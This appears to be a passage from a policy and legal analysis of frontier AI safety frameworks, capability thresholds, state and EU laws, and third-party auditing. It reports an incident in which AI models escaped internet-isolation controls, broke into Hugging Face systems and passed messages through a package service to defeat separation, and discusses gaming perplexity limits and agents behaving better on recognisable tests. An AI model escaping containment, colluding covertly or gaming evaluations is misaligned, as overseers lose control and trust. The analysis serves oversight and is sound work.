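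Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason for giving up the duty to wait. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in 2025. This is more burdensome, but it doesn't require a better test.

Anthropic justifies dropping the duty mainly by citing competition. In version 3.4, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Whether the change was justified therefore depends on a forecast about rivals, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge because it profits from continuing to compete.

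On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should. But a discretionary pause gives engineers no test to pass before releases resume, and outsiders no basis for saying that releases resumed too soon.

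*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. If lawmakers expressed such a limit as a rate of progress, they would have to specify the index, the baseline and the burden of proof in advance, because a developer facing a fine would otherwise argue for a method that gives a low figure, such as 1.1.

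## How specific other developers' frameworks are

Anthropic loosened the link between capability thresholds and required safeguards in 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rely on it. Both have a threshold for models that could help with cyberattacks, so their wording can be compared on the same risk.

### Two thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for cyberattacks. The table compares that level with OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains in plain words.

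| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Test | Automated tests, then closer study, such as attacks by human experts | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to go off before the model reaches the level |
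| Safeguard | Protection against misuse and theft, starting during development | Security against theft at "Security Level 2+"; before outside release, measures against misuse and a safety case |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | "The appropriate governance function" |

Testers can watch a model do what OpenAI's threshold describes. They could set up 50 well-protected systems, have the model attack them without human help and count the attacks that work. They would still have to agree on how many systems are "many" and how well protected each should be. Google DeepMind's threshold describes an effect on the world, which no test can measure directly because it also depends on who the attackers are and what they attack.

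Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, whereas Anthropic's "strong argument" left the baseline open. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less well protected. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still count as adding little risk because a rival has already released something similar. OpenAI's framework contains a comparable allowance. If every developer reasons this way, one poorly protected release lowers the safety standard for all of them.

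"Security Level 2+" leaves Google DeepMind discretion over its security measures, although it looks like the most checkable entry in the table. It starts from a level in RAND's report on protecting model weights and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks and a response team on duty around the clock. But the company adopts RAND's goals, not the report's concrete measures, and it may accept a different level of security that it judges adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. An injured person therefore could not prove a breach just by showing that the response team was off duty at night.

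A court would also want to know who accepted the risk. OpenAI names the bodies involved, but its leaders make the final decision, as Anthropic's do. Google DeepMind's governance section is one paragraph long and names no office or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, calls that section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

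### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach

Google DeepMind requires measures against cyber misuse only before it offers a model to outsiders, though its separate rules on misalignment cover some internal uses. The timing matters because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safeguard that begins at release would never have applied to it.

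Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. A court in a negligence case could use that figure as the burden of precaution in the Hand formula.

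The old framework's one strict rule for a Critical model was that OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after preliminary evidence suggested it might be Critical for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The threshold led to a pause even on uncertain evidence, but OpenAI had left the safeguards undefined until a model needed them, when every week of delay was expensive. A company in that position will be tempted to require only the safeguards it already has ready.

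OpenAI then added two requirements. On September 28, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, it described reviews of both the model and its safeguards at two points: when staff start using the model for ordinary work, outside the isolated research environment, and when the public gets access.

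日本時事新聞 lists some of the evidence OpenAI gathers. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it evades security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

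A review tied to an event is easier to enforce than one that happens "as appropriate". A judge can find out when staff first used a model outside the research environment and ask for a review with an earlier date. To assess whether the review was adequate, the judge would need to know the standard, such as how many evasions in a thousand tests would have kept the model in isolation. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage but does not have to, so a decision it never saw would not break the rule.

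Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to address California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. Anyone relying on an OpenAI promise about research models should check which document contains it.

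### Scores for twelve frameworks

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum level of each risk it is willing to accept, which it could express as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a described scenario.

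The researchers scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance, grouped them under four headings and gave each heading equal weight. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion.

| | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
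|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

OpenAI scored 33% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, with only 11% for governance. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google DeepMind's current framework.

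The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined figure is 75%. A typical company could close much of it by copying its competitors. For instance, other companies could add a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, which only Anthropic described. Competitors' practices could matter in court, as they did in the tugboat case, because a company will struggle to call a measure impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

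Copying would not help with risk analysis, where the combined figure is no higher than OpenAI's own score. Risk analysis includes the acceptance criteria that engineers and courts need most, but no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Nearly all scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, whereas carmakers that follow ISO 21448 have to search for unknown hazards.

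Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason, such as a flaw in the tests, but without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a mistake or weakened its commitment.

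The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A careful company will score badly if it publishes little, and companies can score well by making promises they do not keep. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. The researchers also did not judge whether a provision was good, so a company could earn points for a clearly defined threshold that was far too high. The scoring also required judgment, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores.

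A study of frameworks can miss the companies that have promised least. Stelling and colleagues did not score DeepSeek or Mistral, because neither had published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader ranking, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last.

### Testing a rule from Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for how its models behave. One rule requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a restriction, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

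An engineer could test this rule with tasks that a model can't finish without breaking it. For example, the engineer could ask a programming agent to repair a program without opening a certain folder, when the repair requires a password from that folder. If the logs show that the agent opened the folder, it broke the rule. As with the stop drills, 299 such tasks without a violation would support a claim that the agent breaks the rule less than 1% of the time.

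An agent that gave up on every task would also pass, so each impossible task needs a matching task that the agent can finish by permitted means. If the agent abandoned 60 of the 299 matching tasks (about 20%), it would be obedient but not very useful, and Microsoft would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The agent might also recognise artificial tasks and behave better in them than in real work.

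Workarounds are harder to define. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board. This defeated the separation, but a program that searched the logs for forbidden actions would have missed it if nobody had forbidden the agents to write files there. Software can check whether an agent broke a restriction such as "do not open this folder", but someone has to judge whether an agent defeated the restriction's purpose.

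The rule also applies to the model, while a court has to judge the company. One violation would not prove that Microsoft was careless, since no training method works every time. A court could more easily judge Microsoft against a commitment to keep violations below a stated rate, test for them before each release and hold back any model that failed.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. Developers could tell when a model had reached a threshold by measuring, for example, its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text.

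A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text of N tokens and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

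This measure is attractive for a rule because a developer can calculate it quickly, without a nine-month laboratory trial, and the result is a single number. But the rule would have to specify the text, because a model may predict computer code much better than poetry, and account for differences in how models divide text into tokens. If another model treated the same passage as two long tokens and also gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be the square root of 256, or 16, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token. If the passage is 12 characters long, both models score about 1.6.

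Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers usually measure perplexity on a base model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to carry out long tasks. An agent also becomes more capable with better tools, more time or other agents to work with, none of which changes the model's perplexity. For example, OpenAI's 10,000 agents could achieve far more together than one of them could alone.

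Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. Developers would want a bad score, to stay clear of the threshold, and could get one by submitting a version of the model that mixed each prediction half and half with a random guess. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct token, so the perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to almost 8. The model's ranking of possible tokens would not change, so a user who always took the top-ranked token would get the same text. An inspector with full access to the model could catch this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one built into the training.

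Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could improve their agents without changing their measured perplexity. Kaplan works for a competitor that has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the arithmetic supports his claim that companies could game the limit.

The first objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal than to a limit on perplexity alone, because the proposal would also use other tests. But those tests would need their own limits, and OpenAI has not set even the perplexity threshold. It wants the first safety check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified what result a developer would need to pass.

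## Laws that enforce frameworks developers write themselves

California, New York and the EU have responded to the weakness of voluntary frameworks with similar laws that require the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The regulator enforces what the company wrote, so lawmakers do not have to decide how safe a model should be.

### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion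 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

These numbers describe the size of the harm, but the law sets no acceptable probability for it. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security against theft and internal use of models. A framework without thresholds would break the law, but one with a very high or untestable threshold probably would not.

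The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could apparently act on a weaker version before outsiders see it.

If a company departs from its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law does not specify how to count violations, so releasing a model without a promised test might count as one violation or as one for each day the model stays on sale.

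The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of the law's enforceable sections on developers requires it. The attorney general can penalise a company for missing its own target even if it was careful, but can't penalise a careless company that followed a weak framework. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and show the jury what the company had promised.

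### New York's "in detail"

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) lists the same ten topics, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The attorney general could use those words against a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards, though nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the law, and could perhaps define the level of detail required.

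Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act omits that rule, which would have applied regardless of what a company had promised. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act.

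The change fits a pattern that *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes. The strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

### How the EU code decides whether a risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice describes one way to do so. Its chapter on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must write a "state-of-the-art" framework and take these steps:

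1. Divide each of the four risks into tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level that the model has reached.
2. Describe the safeguards that each tier requires, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.
3. Explain how the tiers show whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify this.
4. Test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and apply a safety margin. The margin allows for later gains in ability, tests that missed some of the model's ability, and safeguards that people get around.
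5. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards and assess the model again. If the model is already on sale, restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

SB 53 does not require measurable tiers or a safety margin. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that providers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. A company can still revise its framework, which weakens this protection, but it must record how and why it did so and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Risk estimates may also be words such as "moderate", which are no easier to check than Anthropic's "very unlikely".

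### What a completed framework looks like

METR wrote a sample for developers to adapt, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The table shows its treatment of cyberattacks.

| Required by the code | METR's sample | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable tier | The model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours | Which challenges to use, and how many |
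| Safeguards for that tier | Before development, security against theft by most attackers; before release, identity checks for users who want advanced hacking help, and monitoring for crime | How to show that the safeguards work |
| A forecast | Blanks for the probability and the number of months | The figures and the reasons for them |
| A safety margin | Margins "appropriate for each systemic risk" | The size of the margin |
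| A decision on acceptability | A structured process that weighs the model's abilities, their likely growth and the safeguards | How much risk is too much |

The tier is much easier to test than Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift", but the result still depends on the margin. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 eight-hour challenges, or 30%. The approximation used earlier for the hiring tool gives an upper bound of about 42% at 95% confidence. If users of earlier models found tools that raised the score by another 10 points, a cautious developer would add those points, get 52% and treat the tier as reached. A rival with the same results could leave them out and stay below the tier, and both developers could call their margins appropriate.

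Other parts of the sample vary in how specific they are. For biological and chemical weapons, the developer must verify that experts cannot find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks, a test that a model's safeguards could fail. The tier for harmful manipulation is blank. For overall risk, METR only lists examples from other documents, such as a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

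In November 2025, METR revised the sample to cover SB 53 and marked which law each passage came from. It also warned that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore address most of the required topics by filling in the sample's blanks, even though METR considers the sample inadequate.

### What a company gains by signing the code

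A company that signs the code can cite its adherence to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, has to show compliance by other adequate means (METR, 2026). Signing protects a company less than following a harmonised standard, because signing does not create a presumption of conformity that the Commission must overcome before finding a breach.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models, and the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks those duties. As with high-risk systems, the maximum for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. On a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

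### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers in California must describe how they test for jailbreaks. One promises 2,000 hours of expert attacks before each release and completes 1,800. The other promises "appropriate" testing and completes 50 hours. The first company has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second can argue that 50 hours was appropriate, and the attorney general would need expert witnesses to prove otherwise. A company lawyer would recommend the second wording, even though the first company tested 36 times as much.

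Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate compliance document for the law, alongside a voluntary policy that can go further. This is consistent with the incentive described above. If a company could be fined for missing any goal it published, it would be sensible to keep its most ambitious goals in a voluntary document.

Other explanations are that statutes define catastrophic risk in their own way and that a compliance document has to cover topics a company might not otherwise discuss together. Anthropic also supported SB 53, partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning commitments as competition grew. The company's compliance framework does more than list good intentions, since it contains tiers for evaluating what models can do.

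Many frameworks were already vague before any of these laws applied. In April 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) criticised Meta for relying on subjective terms such as "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable". The median score of 18% that Stelling and colleagues found also dates from before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic removed detail from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, but this was its voluntary policy, and the company gave other reasons for the change. Scoring each developer's compliance document and voluntary policy on the same criteria would better test whether legal enforcement makes companies vaguer.

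Separating the documents may not work anyway. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition. Anthropic would answer that it had designated a different document, and a court would have to decide.

### Misleading statements and the FTC

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This applies to voluntary policies, blog posts and interviews as well as to the compliance framework. A company that claimed to have finished a test it never ran could not defend itself by saying the claim appeared in a voluntary document. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A plan was not necessarily false when it was published just because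 the company later abandoned it.

Federal consumer law offers a second route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. But vague commitments are harder to enforce here too. Investigators can check a claim like "Outside experts test every model before release," but "we take safety seriously" is too general for most customers to rely on.

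The FTC's power over unfair practices does not depend on what a company promised, so a company could not avoid it by publishing less. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the weighing of costs and benefits in a negligence case. It would be harder to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened and whose probability experts dispute.

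In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News (October 2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. After these investigations, the FTC may decide that neither company broke the law, but the files could show whether the companies' public statements matched their practice.

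### Minimum standards for an adequate framework

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a more direct remedy. The blueprint in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls for a federal regulator to set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. For each risk, the developer would have to explain how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, when it would notify the government, and which thresholds, expressed as model behavior or test results, require it to respond.

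Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. The company that promised "appropriate" testing would pass the first check but could fail the second. It would gain little from vague wording if the regulator could reject the framework.

The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower the required safety margin. It could require a stronger measure than most companies use if one developer had shown that the measure was feasible. This gives developers a new reason not to publish strict safeguards, because they may have to keep them permanently. A developer might still publish one if catching up would cost its competitors more.

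Bank regulation offers a precedent for common standards. Ayobami says that before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks invented the economic scenarios they used to test their own finances. After a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to predict the effects. Ayobami wants AI regulators to define risk levels through lists of tasks, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Each level would trigger fixed duties. Applying these rules would still require some judgment, because a model would also reach a level by doing an unlisted task of equal difficulty or danger, and the developer would have to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

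In Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identified three serious bills on advanced AI as of December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would replace developers' own promises:

- **FRONTIER Act.** The revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep much of their freedom to choose their own thresholds.
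- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to the FDA's approval of the heart catheter, though its value as evidence of due care would depend on how thorough the review was.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

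None of the three would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act had wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

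### The risk of freezing immature science

Anthropic wants a federal law that makes developers' practices visible but does not "lock in specific technical approaches" that may stop making sense. Its own 2023 policy supports this concern. If Congress had copied that policy into law, developers might still have to maintain a sixfold safety buffer that nobody could measure, which would take staff time away from developing better tests.

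Regular updates would help only if they were fast enough. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A developer that released a model every three months would release about eight between reviews. ARI's rule against lower safety margins could also make a bad standard hard to remove. A regulator replacing a useless test would have to show that safety did not suffer, which is difficult when nobody can measure the safety margin.

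The objection is much weaker against a requirement to be precise. A law can require each developer to publish a measurable threshold, the number of hours its testers will spend, and the result that would stop a release, while letting the developer choose all three. The EU code already does this in part by requiring measurable tiers. If a test became outdated, the developer could replace it and explain why.

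Precise promises can still be too weak, so a regulator would need the power to reject them and enough experts to know when. The chairs of the EU code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted much higher pay for technical staff, because AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute are competing for the same people.

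## Who checks that a requirement has been met

A regulator with too few experts has to rely on someone else's report that a developer met its requirements, and that report is only as reliable as the check it is based on. A record of 299 successful stop drills is good evidence if someone timed the drills honestly, but almost none if a manager filled in the spreadsheet from memory.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

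A company can carry out a conformity assessment itself, hire someone to do it, or submit to an assessor that a government chooses.

| Who checks | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | American car safety standards; "internal control" under the EU's AI Act | The company wants to pass |
| An outside assessor that the company chooses and pays | Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001; most notified bodies | The assessor may fear losing a client |
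| A government agency, or an assessor it chooses | The FDA's approval of the heart catheter; approval of automated lane-keeping under UN rules | The agency may lack staff or expertise |

American carmakers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it buys some cars, tests them and can order a recall. A carmaker may not certify a car if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false. The system suits requirements that the agency can check by repeating a test, such as the federal braking standard, under which a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres under set conditions.

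The provider of a hiring tool in the EU also assesses its own product. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which an authority can check against the documentation.

Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider usually chooses and pays it, but a national authority supervises it. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. For biometric systems intended for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does this job instead.

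ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know and how they decide how long an audit should take. Anthropic announced its certificate six months earlier, so its first audit could not have followed the finished standard. An auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 may be better at spotting a weak risk assessment, but still has no limit on harm to enforce.

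An independent assessor can work for the company being assessed. Under ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a car's electronics, the assessor of the most safety-critical functions must be independent of the development team's managers, budget and release decisions. An employee from another department can qualify. This protects the assessor from pressure by the project manager, but not from pressure by a chief executive who wants to release the car quickly.

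### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

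About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. So more than half of the factories that auditors passed were over the limit (at least 52 of every 93). Many of the invented readings were just below the limit.

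Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The factories they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. The researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

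The auditors lied despite the precise limit, but the engineers could prove it because both had measured the same chimney against the same number. A regulator could check assessors this way for some AI requirements. Suppose it repeats a randomly chosen fifth of an assessor's tests. If the assessor has invented ten results, the chance that the regulator repeats at least one of those tests is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

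Repeating a test on an AI model is difficult because the regulator would need the same version of the model in the same harness, the software around the model that lets it act as an agent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said reproducing a result may require the model's weights, and that a better harness could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

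Other parts of the trial transfer less well to AI. Gujarat had many auditors to assign, while few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and some of those have worked with the developers for years. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat, where the regulator could punish factories or even close them. An honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody has the power to act on it. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe the way an engineer measures smoke, so a similar trial for AI could show whether assessors reported test results truthfully, but probably not whether the world became safer.

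### What a certifier owes to the people harmed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with European safety certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that had examined the design file and audited the quality system. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants, and because the company went bankrupt, many of these women sought compensation from TÜV.

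Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had announced its visits in advance and had not looked at PIP's business records. Schmitt argued that a glance at delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages from them to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in a case that other women had brought.

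Schmitt's case was difficult partly because the rules were not specific enough. If they had required notified bodies to compare a manufacturer's silicone purchases with its implant sales, she could have proved a breach by showing that TÜV had not done so. The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. For AI, a similar rule might require a notified body to compare the training data a provider describes with the data the provider used. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, but an injured person would still have to establish under national law that the body owed them a duty.

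The PIP case also shows the limit of an audit that relies on documents the company supplies. An AI developer could give an assessor a safer version of a model than the one its customers or staff use. The test results would be accurate for that version but would not show whether the model in use meets the requirement.

### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to its systems, are one answer to that problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, stands to gain work from this argument, but the order of events supports it.

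In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar promise, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

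| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
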